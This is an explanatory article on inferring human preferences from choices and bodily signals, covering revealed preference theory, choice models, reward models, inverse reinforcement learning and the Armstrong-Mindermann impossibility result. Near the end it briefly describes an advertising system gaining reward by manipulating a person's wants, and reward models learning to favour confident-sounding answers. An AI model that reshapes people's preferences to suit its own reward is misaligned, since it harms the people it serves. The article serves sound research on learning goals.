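# Inferring human preferences from behavioural and biometric data, and whether the results show what people really want

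## Choices, statements, bodily signals and what each can show

Preference inference uses data about a person to work out which of several options that person prefers. Economists have long done this with records of purchases and journeys. Streaming services, social media companies and chatbot developers now do it by computer for millions of people at a time. They use behavioural data, which are records of what a person does (purchases, routes, clicks, reading time, mouse movement). Some researchers add biometric data, meaning measurements of the body such as gaze, facial movement, pulse, skin conductance and brain activity. This sense of "biometric" is wider than the legal one, which concerns identification. An engineer can use either kind of data to build a preference model, a model that predicts which of several options a person prefers. Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts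 well has also captured what the person wants.

Suppose Maya has a free hour after work. She watches a reality show, as she has on most evenings this month, although the same menu offers documentaries. When a colleague asks what she likes, she says she prefers documentaries. But if she looked over a record of her month and thought about it, she would rather have spent the hour on the phone with her sister than watching either.

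Maya's revealed preference is the ranking we infer from her choices by assuming that she chooses what she ranks highest, which puts the reality show first. Her stated preference is what she says she prefers when asked, which is documentaries. Her reflective preference is what she would endorse after adequate information and thought, which is the phone call. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) uses "ideal preferences" for much the same thing, the desires people would have if they were rational and informed. Philosophers disagree about how much information and thought is adequate, and whether the result would still be the person's own view.

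Choices and bodily signals can contain information that a person's reflective answer leaves out, so they should not be dismissed as noise. On Sunday, for example, Maya may forget how tired she is on a Tuesday, while her viewing record reflects it. Investigators can also get opposite rankings from honest answers by changing the form of the question. Marginal Revolution's *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) describes a survey about two dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and in perfect condition. People who valued only one of them gave the smaller, undamaged dictionary the higher average value, but people who valued both together put the larger one ahead. The likely reason is that few people know how many entries a good dictionary has, so the number means little without another to compare it with. The reversal is therefore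 partly due to missing information and does not show that people have no view about dictionaries.

### Samuelson's theory and its consistency condition

Revealed preference began as an attempt to do economics without making claims about people's minds. Earlier economists had explained purchases by utility, a psychic satisfaction that nobody could measure and few could define. In his Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, Paul Samuelson (1970) recalled that this explanation had become circular. Economists insisted that people maximise their utility but, when asked what utility was, answered that people would presumably not have acted as they did unless the act maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson remarked that without the word "utility", this explanation amounts to "people do what they do".

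In 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to replace utility with something observable. If a shopper buys basket A when she could have afforded basket B, she reveals a preference for A over B. Under the consistency condition now known as the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference, she must not buy B on another occasion when she could have afforded A.

Take basket A to be 2 loaves of bread and 4 cheeses, and basket B to be 6 loaves and 1 cheese.

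| Prices in dollars | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1: bread 1, cheese 2 | 10 | 8 | A |
| Week 2: bread 2, cheese 1 | 8 | 13 | B |
| Week 2, other prices: bread 1, cheese 4 | 18 | 10 | B |

In week 1 she spends 10 dollars on A although B would have cost only 8, so she reveals a preference for A. If the prices in the second row then hold in week 2, she spends 13 dollars on B although A would have cost 8. No single ranking can put A above B and B above A, so either her tastes have changed or she is not following a ranking. The third row contains no contradiction, because she has only 10 dollars to spend and A costs 18. We therefore can't infer from her purchase of B how she ranks the two.

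Unlike the older theory, revealed preference theory can be refuted. Samuelson said the idea came to him during an argument with one of his teachers, when he saw that two observed situations, each with its prices and quantities, were enough to refute the claim that a consumer maximises anything. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended the condition to longer chains of choices, so that a shopper who reveals a preference for A over B and for B over C may not then reveal one for C over A. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function, which gives each option a number, from a finite set of choices. As Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, a programme that set out to eliminate utility from economics ended up with tools for deriving it. Economists now fit such a function to observed choices and use it to predict choices among options they have not observed.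 A recommender system that ranks films by past clicks does essentially the same thing.

Passing the test shows only that some ranking fits a shopper's purchases. A smoker who buys cigarettes every week, whatever the price, can pass it perfectly even if he wishes every week that he did not buy them. Many people fail tests of this general sort. Li cites two experiments by Cettolin and Riedl on choice under uncertainty, in which about half of the participants chose in ways that standard models of rational preference do not allow.

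### Motives and beliefs behind a choice

Samuelson's theory can be read as saying that choices are evidence about preferences or, more strongly, that a preference in economics is just a pattern in choices. Beck calls the stronger reading behaviourism. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that on this reading the theory starts from choices, the preference ordering is a formal representation of them, and consistency is a property of the choices themselves, defined without reference to any motive.

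Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that choice and preference can differ, using the prisoner's dilemma as one example. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. Each gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. Suppose each suspect cares only about his own sentence but stays silent because he follows a social rule against informing. An observer who infers preferences directly from behaviour will wrongly conclude that each man prefers the outcome of silence to a shorter sentence for himself. By assumption, each prefers the shorter sentence and stays silent only because of the rule.

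A defender of revealed preference can answer that the rule is part of the preference, because "preference" should cover everything that moves a person to choose. This definition is consistent, and it may be all we need to predict what the suspect will do next time. But if preferences include every influence on choice, including habit and social pressure, we can no longer assume that satisfying them makes a person better off, and that assumption is usually the reason for inferring them.

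A more general difficulty is that every choice depends on beliefs, so a choice reveals a preference only given what the chooser believed about the options. Beck gives an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, in which Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she mistakes it for avocado cream. Anyone who concludes that Sam likes eating wasabi by the spoonful will predict her next meal badly. Beliefs matter even when they are correct. A diner who wants a vegetarian dish orders falafel only because she believes it is vegetarian. If she believed it wasn't, she would order something else, though her preference would be the same.

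Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of this but denies that it refutes the theory. She argues that economists need to bring in beliefs only when they describe the options a person chooses between. On that account, Sam chose "a spoonful of what looks like avocado cream", and preference can remain a behavioural notion. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, had argued, by contrast, that economists had mistaken the reasonable demand that their theories be testable for a ban on mentioning subjective states, and that they should drop the phrase "revealed preference" altogether. Whether Sam's belief belongs in her preference or in the description of her options, anyone who builds a preference model has to find out what she believed, because the record of what she ate does not contain it.

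Describing the options in finer detail also weakens the consistency test. Beck discusses another of Thoma's examples, in which a person drinks coffee one day and tea the next because she has an important meeting on the second day and wants to stay calm. Her choices conflict if the options are described as "coffee" and "tea", but not if they are described as "coffee on an ordinary day" and "tea before a meeting". The finer description is reasonable here, but an analyst who may always add another circumstance can explain away any reversal, which makes the consistency condition impossible to refute. The analyst needs some independent reason for saying which circumstances mattered to the person.

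Beck also argues that if a preference for the vegetarian dish is only the pattern of choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. Samuelson had wanted to escape almost the same circularity. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, therefore treat preferences as real phenomena that nobody observes directly, like electrons in physics. Beck leans towards a similar view, and it seems the better one for inferring preferences. If a preference is a state that helps to cause choices, then choices are good evidence of it, statements and bodily signals can be evidence too, and any of them can mislead.

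### The standard choice formula

Samuelson's condition is all or nothing, and real people waver. Somebody who likes tea better than coffee may still take coffee one day in five. The standard way to allow for this is to predict how often a person will choose an option:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(R(A) − R(B))))

Here R(A) and R(B) are the values of the two options to the chooser, b measures how reliably the choices follow those values, and "exp" is the exponential function. When the options have equal value, the formula gives each a probability of one half. If A is worth one unit more than B and b is 1, the person chooses A about 73% of the time. If b is 3 instead, the figure is about 95%, and if b is 0, it is 50%, because the choices don't depend on value. In this model, people make mistakes most often between options of nearly equal value, where mistakes matter least.

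To infer preferences, the analyst works backwards from the observed choices to the values of R that make them most probable. If a commuter takes the train on 75 of 100 comparable mornings and the bus on 25, then b(R(train) − R(bus)) is the natural logarithm of 75/25, or about 1.1. The data determine only this product, because a gap in value of 1.1 with b at 1 would produce the same expected split between train and bus as a gap of 0.55 with b at 2. The commuter may care a good deal about the difference and choose somewhat erratically, or care less and choose more steadily, and the analyst cannot tell which from the counts alone. Analysts normally set b to a convenient number, so the scale of R is a convention.

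The formula also assumes that errors scatter around the right answer, but Sam's do not. If she mistakes wasabi for avocado every time, she will choose it every time, and the fitted model will assign wasabi a high value with great confidence. More data of the same kind would only increase confidence in that wrong value.

Values alone also do not explain why a person chose as they did. If the trains on a certain line are both faster and quieter than the buses, we cannot learn from that line's ticket sales, however many we record, which of the two advantages passengers pay for. To find out, researchers often describe imaginary journeys, some fast and noisy and others slow and quiet, and ask people which they would take. The answers are called stated preferences, and researchers can analyse them with the same formula.

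Comparison-based reward models use the same formula. A reward model is trained to predict how highly people would rate an output, and developers then use it to train another system, such as a chatbot. Raters look at two answers to the same question and pick the better one. Training adjusts the model until its scores, used as R(A) and R(B) in the formula, make the raters' picks as probable as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function (a rule that assigns such numbers to outcomes or actions) from observed behaviour, often uses a related formula for whole sequences of actions. Everything said above about Sam also applies to the raters. If most of them mistake confident answers for correct ones, the model will learn to score confidence highly. Li objects more broadly that developers using such methods treat preferences as instances of people's values, although preferences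 can be superficial or fleeting.

### From a bodily signal back to a feeling

Suppose Maya's watch records her pulse, which quickens during the reality show's quarrels. Concluding that she likes the quarrels would be a reverse inference, which means reasoning back from a signal to the mental state that is supposed to have caused it. The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack examined this kind of reasoning about brain scans in a 2006 paper, *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*. An experimenter who gives people a task and sees a brain region become active learns that the task tends to activate that region. Inferring the mental process from the active region is much less secure, because many other processes may activate the same region. The inference is more secure when the signal is more selective, meaning that fewer other processes produce it.

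Bayes' rule makes the point exact. Imagine a signal that appears in 80% of the cases in which a person likes an item and in 40% of the cases in which the person does not, and let the person like 30% of all items. Out of 100 items, the person likes 30, and the signal appears for 24 of those. It also appears for 28 of the 70 items that the person does not like. That makes 52 appearances, of which 24 go with liking:

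P(liking given the signal) = (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.52 ≈ 46%

When a signal that accompanies liking four times out of five appears, it is thus slightly more likely to be a false alarm than a true one, so a device that treats each appearance as proof of enjoyment will be wrong more often than right. Still, the signal's appearance raises the probability of liking from 30% to 46%, and its absence lowers it to about 12%. A shop that only wants to put its better guesses at the top of a page can use this information.

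If the signal appeared for only 10% of the items a person does not like, the probability that they like an item when it appears would rise from 46% to about 77%. The probability also depends on how many items the person likes overall. For someone who likes 60% of items, the original signal would give 75%. A researcher who reports only how often the signal appears for liked items therefore leaves out two numbers we need, how often it appears for other items and what share of items the person likes. Adding a second signal also helps, but less than one might expect. If it were as accurate as the first, and independent of it among both liked and other items, the two together would raise the probability to about 63%. Pulse and skin conductance are unlikely to be independent in this way because both respond to excitement.

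### Three separate inferences

Between Maya's pulse and what she would want for her evenings there are three steps, each of which can fail while the others hold.

Her quickened pulse is evidence of arousal, meaning how strongly something stirs a person. It is much weaker evidence of valence, meaning whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. She may be enjoying the quarrel or disliking it, or she may just have run up the stairs.

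Even if bodily signals correctly show that a viewer enjoys the quarrels in a show, this does not establish how she ranks the show against other options. She might still choose a quiet film if one were on offer. Choices and clicks are more direct evidence of preference because they do not require an inference from the body, but interpreting them requires assumptions about what she believed and which options she had noticed.

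Even a correct ranking of Maya's preferences among tonight's programmes does not show whether she would stand by that ranking after looking at her record for the month. Li mentions a harder version of this problem, in which people adapt their preferences to narrow circumstances. If someone has stopped wanting what she could never have, her statements, choices and feelings may all agree, so comparing them would not reveal that her preferences had adapted.

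If each of the three steps were right in 80% of the cases in which the earlier ones were right, all three would be right in only about 51% of cases. Each step also needs its own check. A report from the person at the moment of the signal is evidence about her mental state, and a new choice among known options is evidence about her preference. Neither shows what she would endorse. To learn that, researchers have to give her the information and time to think, and then ask her.

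## Inferring goals from choices when people make mistakes

Nora passes a doughnut shop on her way home from work. On 8 evenings out of 10 she stops for a doughnut as her supper, and on the other 2 she eats salad at home. A friend who wanted to cook for her would have to decide whether the 8 evenings show what she wants or what she fails to resist. Researchers face the same decision when they try to build machines that learn people's goals by watching them. They usually approach it using inverse reinforcement learning.

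### From choices to a reward function

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a person's policy, or a sample of the actions it produces, and infers the reward function behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) explain in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine could copy the policy without the reward function, but needs the reward function to do better than the person or to act well in situations where nobody has observed them.

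In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an algorithm that looks for the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This suits a person who always takes the best action. If Nora's evenings are alike, she does not, because she eats a doughnut on some and a salad on others, and they cannot both be the better supper. In 2008 Brian Ziebart and colleagues allowed for random error by assuming that people take each course of action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value. With two options, this is the standard choice formula with b set to 1. Researchers call people who behave this way "noisily rational" or "Boltzmann-rational". *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) points out that methods of this kind also assume the person plans with a correct picture of how the world responds to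 their actions.

Nora's odds of 8 to 2 then give a gap in value of ln 4, about 1.39, in favour of the doughnut. Some of the uncertainty in such an estimate doesn't matter, because adding 5 to both values or doubling them both leaves her ranking unchanged. Other uncertainty disappears with more observation. If the shop is also the only warm place on the road, she may be going there for the warmth, and we can check by watching whether she still goes in July.

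Nora's mistakes are harder to deal with. Suppose that being near the shop adds a temporary temptation worth 2, which affects her choice at the door but is not part of what she generally wants for supper. The gap of 1.39 is the sum of this temptation and her lasting preference, so her lasting preference is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and she prefers salad by 0.61. Suppose instead that b is −1, so Nora tends to pick the option she values less. Her same choices would then imply that she prefers salad by 1.39.

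| Assumption about her errors | Lasting preference | Predicted share of doughnuts at the shop | Predicted share if she orders supper at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error, b = 1 | Doughnut by 1.39 | 80% | 80% |
| Random error, b = 1, and a temptation of 2 near the shop | Salad by 0.61 | 80% | 35% |
| A tendency to choose the worse option, b = −1 | Salad by 1.39 | 80% | 80% |

We couldn't learn which row is right by watching her at the shop on more evenings. Orders she places at noon from her desk might help, if we assume she isn't tempted there. But even if she orders a doughnut on 35 noons out of 100, as the temptation account predicts, someone could still argue that her evening choices show what she wants and that the noon orders are the mistake, because at noon she underestimates how tired and hungry she will be. Her orders, at any hour, can't distinguish b = −1 from b = 1, because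 reversing the sign of b and of every value leaves every prediction unchanged.

### Estimating the bias along with the preference

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) estimated a person's biases along with their preferences. The main bias was hyperbolic discounting, in which an outcome d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, each step is a minute, and Nora values a doughnut at 6 and a salad at 10. The doughnut shop is 4 minutes from her office, on her way home, and the salad is at home, 7 minutes from the office. When she leaves work, the doughnut counts for 6/5 = 1.2 and the salad for 10/8 = 1.25, so she plans to have the salad. At the shop door, the doughnut counts for its full 6 and the salad, still 3 minutes away, for 10/4 = 2.5, so she goes in for the doughnut.

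Her route home depends on whether she expects this. A "Naive" planner, as Evans and colleagues call her, assumes that she will weigh the options later as she does now, so she takes the shortest route and gives in when she reaches the shop. A "Sophisticated" planner predicts that she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that simulates people who differ in how much they value each place to eat, how impatient they are, whether they foresee their own impatience, how much random error they make and which shops they believe are open. For each combination, the program calculates how probable the observed route would be. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each combination, such as "values salad somewhat more, and is quite impatient", given that route. The prior is uniform over a fixed range for each unknown.

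Now suppose that Nora takes the longer street on her 2 salad evenings. If she preferred doughnuts and sometimes erred at random, this would be a strange error, because she would be walking further to get the supper she likes less. The detour makes sense if she wants salad and doesn't trust herself near the doughnut shop. But she may also enjoy the walk, or she may have been heading for a noodle bar on that street without knowing that it had closed. Evans and colleagues tried a similar case, with a closed noodle shop on the way to a vegetarian café, and their program assigned some probability to the mistaken belief as well as to temptation and random error. A detour is therefore evidence of a bias, but it doesn't rule out other explanations.

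They also compared the program's inferences with people's. In one experiment, 50 people saw an imaginary diner choose a doughnut shop in two episodes and take a detour to the café in a third. The program put the probability that the diner preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of the people thought the diner preferred it. The second figure has a margin of error of 7 points either way, so it is compatible with an even split. The program's figure is also a degree of confidence, while the people's is a share of respondents, so their closeness shows little. The experiment does show that many people don't equate the option someone chooses most often with the one they value most, because if everyone did, hardly anyone would have picked the café.

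In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of one of two routes. Evans and colleagues sorted all but a few of these into four types. The three types that people gave most often were also the three that the program rated highest, which is modest agreement with only four types to rank. Without prior information about the diner, people gave false beliefs and simple preferences as explanations more often than temptation, and the program also rated them higher.

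All these comparisons use onlookers' guesses as the standard, but the diners were imaginary, so they had no real preferences to check the guesses against. Evans and colleagues acknowledged the problem and listed a better standard among their priorities for further work. Their method also needs someone to list the possible biases in advance. If Nora goes into the shop because the shopkeeper is an old friend, but nobody has listed friendship, the program will attribute her visits to a mix of impatience, taste and error.

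### The Armstrong-Mindermann theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann asked whether perfect data would solve the problem. With perfect data, we would know exactly what Nora would do in every possible situation, which is called her policy π. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy. All of Nora's biases and false beliefs belong to the planner. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if p(R) = π, meaning that the planner, given that reward function, would produce exactly what she does.

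The policies considered here fix one action for each situation. Nora's policy has this form if we count the date as part of the situation. It then lists a doughnut for eight dates and a salad for two.

Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p, and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

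The second part only explains what "can produce" means. The first is true because a planner can ignore the reward function R and always output π, Nora's actual policy. Her complete record is therefore compatible with any R, whether it represents a love of doughnuts, a love of salad, or a desire to pass as many lamp posts as possible.

Nobody would accept this planner as a description of Nora. But our reason for rejecting it can't come from her record, which it fits perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann give three pairs of this kind, which they call degenerate:

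| Pair | Planner | Reward function | Nora on this account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Outputs π whatever the reward function | 0 for every action | Wants nothing at all |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever π does, 0 for anything else | Always does what she wants least |

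The greedy pair is close to the strongest version of revealed preference, which holds that Nora's choices define her preferences. It is useless to a machine meant to help her choose better, because it implies that her choices can't be improved.

#### The cost of acting on the wrong pair

A machine that serves Nora without knowing her reward function may do badly by her. The regret of a policy π under a reward function R is the difference between the value that the best policy would achieve and the value that π achieves:

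Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues on machines whose reward signal may be corrupted in any way. Whatever policy such a machine follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy and reward function.

Suppose a machine must serve Nora either a doughnut or salad for supper, and each is worth between −1 and 1 to her. The machine's regret is the reward she loses by not getting the better dish. It is at most 2, for example when the machine serves a doughnut worth −1 and salad is worth 1. If the machine always serves the same dish, some reward function gives it that maximum regret. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other rule guarantees less. So without any assumption about how Nora's choices relate to her goals, the machine can't guarantee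 a better result than a coin toss, though an actual guess might turn out well.

#### The link to Hume

Armstrong and Mindermann present their result as an instance of a problem from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises only about what is. In their version, what Nora does is the "is" and her reward function is the "ought". The problem also shows up in the probabilities. To say how likely her policy would be if she preferred salad, we have to consider every planner she might have, work out the probability of her policy under each, and add up the results, weighted by how probable each planner was to begin with:

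P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

Someone has to supply the starting probabilities P(p) before the sum can be calculated or Bayes' rule applied, because her behaviour does not provide them.

### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually rely on Occam's razor, a preference for the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this fails for choosing between pairs of planners and reward functions, even though a planner that ignores all rewards looks contrived. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

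Running the planner in any compatible pair on its reward function produces the policy, so the program for a pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. A degenerate pair consists of the policy and a few extra lines, such as "give 1 to whatever this policy does and 0 to anything else". If Nora's policy took a million characters to write down and those lines took 200, the greedy pair would be within a few hundred characters of the shortest pair. The same holds for the indifferent and anti-greedy pairs.

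The true pair also has an opposite, made by negating both the planner and the reward function. The planner −p does with any reward function what p would do with its negative, so −p(R) = p(−R). If (p, R) is compatible with Nora's policy, so is (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. In the opposite pair, Nora has the reverse of her real goals and acts against them, as with b = −1 in the earlier table. The program for this pair is at most two minus signs longer, so simplicity can't separate Nora's goals from their exact reverse, and a machine that picked the reverse would work towards what she most wants to avoid.

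Armstrong and Mindermann go further and argue that any pair we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to account for how strongly each bias affects Nora. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include how much of each price was due to bias. People also disagree about such matters. In a study by Joan Miller, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a famous puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their claim about complexity is a conjecture, but the rest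 of the case doesn't depend on it. Even if the reasonable pair were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would give us no reason to choose it.

Program length depends on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the reasonable pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this objection and restrict their result to languages in which operations such as "find the largest" and "reverse the sign" take only short programs. The restriction seems fair, because whoever designed the special language would have had to know Nora's goals already. Armstrong and Mindermann also tried several repairs. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't remove them either, because the greedy pair has a trivial planner and the indifferent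 pair has a trivial reward function. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would still allow a mixed pair that is indifferent in some situations and greedy in others.

### What the theorem leaves intact

The theorem does not limit how well behaviour can be predicted. It assumes perfect prediction, and every compatible pair predicts the same actions. A baker who wants to know how many doughnuts to make can count Nora's visits and ignore her planner.

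It also doesn't rule out inference under stated assumptions. If Nora's errors are random and b is 1, the data still imply that she prefers doughnuts by 1.39. Armstrong and Mindermann call the required premises normative assumptions. These are beliefs about which goals are likely, or about what counts as a mistake, that nobody can derive from the observations. One example is that a craving that lasts only while Nora stands at the door is not part of what she wants. Another is that people achieve their own goals better than they would by choosing at random, which is weak enough that almost everyone would accept it. This second assumption removes the opposite pair and the anti-greedy pair but not the greedy pair, and we still can't tell whether Nora's evening choices show a taste or a temptation.

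People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Because the theorem applies to human observers as well as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions. This makes them somewhat optimistic, since a few shared assumptions might be enough for data to determine the rest. Armstrong later proposed ways to collect these assumptions from people's judgements.

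The theorem covers only what an outside observer can see, so information about how a person reaches a decision might still help us infer their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, we could tell which calculation she had made, provided we knew what the program's variables stood for. Whether brain recordings could do the same for a person also depends on knowing what the recorded activity stands for.

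In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion without the theorem. He imagines a machine with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The machine must produce any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this version "easy" because it removes every practical obstacle, but he considers it still unsolved.

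He argues that if we only want a machine to perform as well as an expert, a more accurate model of the expert is always better. But a machine that imitated Nora perfectly would buy doughnuts on 8 evenings out of 10. To do better than she does, it needs a model of her mistakes, so that it can separate the behaviour to keep from the behaviour to drop. We can't train this model by rewarding accurate predictions, because accuracy doesn't distinguish the good part of her decisions from the bad.

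Christiano grants that simple error models have worked in narrow domains where people behave almost rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but he doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. This limit seems right, because a driver's goal is rarely in dispute and a wrong turn is easy to recognise as a mistake, which makes the normative assumptions easy to justify. Goals and mistakes are harder to identify even in a choice of what to eat for supper.

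A machine's own influence on people makes the problem worse. Suppose that an advertising system sends Nora pictures of doughnuts until she goes in every evening. One explanation is that she is rational and newly fond of doughnuts. Another is that her goals are unchanged and the system has overridden her planning. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine may gain by such overriding even if it assigns the first explanation a low probability. It can make her want something very easy to supply, and the large reward it would earn if the first explanation were true can outweigh the low probability.

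### Learning a person's planner from data

Learning a person's bias from data could avoid the danger of assuming the wrong one. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this by replacing the planner with a neural network. The theorem ruled out learning the bias without assumptions, so they looked for weak ones. In both of their methods, they assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one, they also assumed that they already knew the person's goals in some tasks, from which the network could learn how the person plans. In the other, they assumed that the person was close to optimal, so they first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner and then adjusted it to the data.

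Shah and colleagues inferred a reward function from the behaviour of a simulated agent on a 14-by-14 grid, where seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. Some agents were optimal and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type came with and without random noise. The researchers then planned as well as possible with the inferred reward function and measured how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

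| How the researchers modelled the agent | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Assumed to be optimal | 67.0% |
| Assumed to be noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Planner learned, near-optimal start | 86.4% |
| Planner learned, goals known in some tasks | 89.5% |
| Planner learned, no near-optimal start, no known goals | 2.6% |

Learning the planner therefore helped, provided that one of the extra assumptions was made. Shah and colleagues were still cautious, because their network could only approximate planning. For an optimal agent, an exact planner earned 98.1%, while the network trained on known goals earned 86.9%, and they concluded that this loss was much larger than the benefit of learning. Their detailed results only partly support this conclusion. The exact planner, which assumed an optimal agent, beat the learned ones for every agent without noise, including the biased ones.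 But it earned less than 10% for two of the noisy agents and averaged only 71.9% across all agents.

The last row of the table illustrates the theorem. Without the near-optimal start, the network correctly predicted 72.4% of an optimal agent's actions in new mazes, compared with 63.6% with that start. But the reward function it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5%. The same happened with the short-sighted and overconfident agents. Steinhardt and Evans had warned of this in an essay on inverse reinforcement learning, arguing that machine learning is good at predicting what we can observe but offers much less help in determining whether a model's hidden quantities are right.

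*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends the idea of learning from known cases by training a system to infer the reward function directly from behaviour, even when that behaviour is flawed. This may work well where researchers can supply correct examples. For Nora, they would need examples of evenings when we already know what she wanted. We would have to take her word for that or rely on someone else's judgement, and treating either as correct is the normative assumption.

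### Adding other kinds of evidence

Nora may also give evidence of her goals by telling her phone to stop showing offers from the shop, asking a colleague to walk home with her, or saying outright that she is trying to eat better. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed how to interpret all such acts with one formula. The researcher specifies the set of options the person was choosing from, often without thinking of it as a choice, and a "grounding" that links each option to what the machine would do. The probability that the person chooses an option is then proportional to exp(b × the reward of what it leads to).

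A robot's off switch shows how this works. A person who presses it has chosen to stop the robot where it is instead of letting it finish its course, so the press is evidence that standing still is better than whatever the robot was about to do. Jeon and colleagues treat spoken instructions, physical corrections, praise and punishment in the same way. They even include the state of a room, since a carpet that nobody has walked on suggests that its owners want people to keep off it. They combine several kinds of evidence by multiplying the probabilities, assuming that each act depends only on the reward function and not on the other acts. In their simulations, the robot learned most from demonstrations at the beginning, and comparisons between two options became more useful later.

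This helps because some acts rule out explanations that others leave open. But the theorem still applies, because pressing, speaking and dismissing offers are all behaviour, and so are already part of the complete policy that Armstrong and Mindermann take as given. The normative assumption is in the formula, which treats every act as an approximately rational choice.

Suppose that Nora, asked at lunch on ten days what she would like for supper, names salad nine times. If we set b to 1 for both kinds of evidence and leave out temptation, 9 of the 20 observations favour the doughnut, and the model estimates a preference for salad of ln(11/9), about 0.20. It predicts a doughnut 45% of the time in both settings, but she chose one 80% of the time at the shop and 10% of the time at lunch, so something differs between the two settings. We could improve the fit by adding temptation to the evening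 choices, which would imply that she wants salad, or by adding a wish to look healthy to the lunchtime answers, which would imply that she wants the doughnut.

The assumed set of options can also be wrong. If Nora had no salad at home on 4 of her 8 doughnut evenings, we can't use those evenings to infer whether she prefers doughnuts to salad. On the other 6 evenings she chose the doughnut 4 times and the salad twice, so the estimate of her preference for the doughnut falls from 1.39 to ln 2, or 0.69. Jeon and colleagues warn that a machine with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward function than a designer would have written by hand.

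Some situations reveal more about preferences than others. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, studied yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, in which a person's preferences consist of how they trade one kind of mistake against another. Suppose that Nora can't tell from her office whether the shop is open, and sets out whenever she thinks the chance is at least 20%. If she is indifferent at exactly 20%, she must regard missing a doughnut as four times as bad as a wasted walk, because 0.2 × 4 equals 0.8 × 1. When the answer is obvious, people with different trade-offs act alike. Laidlaw and Russell proved that preferences of this kind are easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain, and that under certain conditions this works even for people who don't decide optimally. Her choices show how she trades one mistake against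 the other as she sets out, but not whether she would endorse that trade-off.

### How wrong models of human error distort the result

Since we need some model of human error and none will be exactly right, it matters how much an error in the model changes the inferred reward. Nora's estimated preference for the doughnut is 1.39 − t, where t is the temptation we assume, so an error in t changes the estimate by the same amount. If the true temptation is 1.5 and we assume 1.3, we conclude that she prefers the doughnut by 0.09, when she actually prefers the salad by 0.11. The ranking is wrong, but the two suppers are nearly equal in value to her, so acting on it would leave her only slightly worse off.

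A wrong value for b does less damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that assuming the wrong level of random noise only rescales the reward function, as with the commuter's train and bus. The doughnut therefore still gets the higher inferred reward, as long as b is positive. When a person departs from the assumed model in other ways, the inferred reward has a bias that "no amount of demonstrations" will remove.

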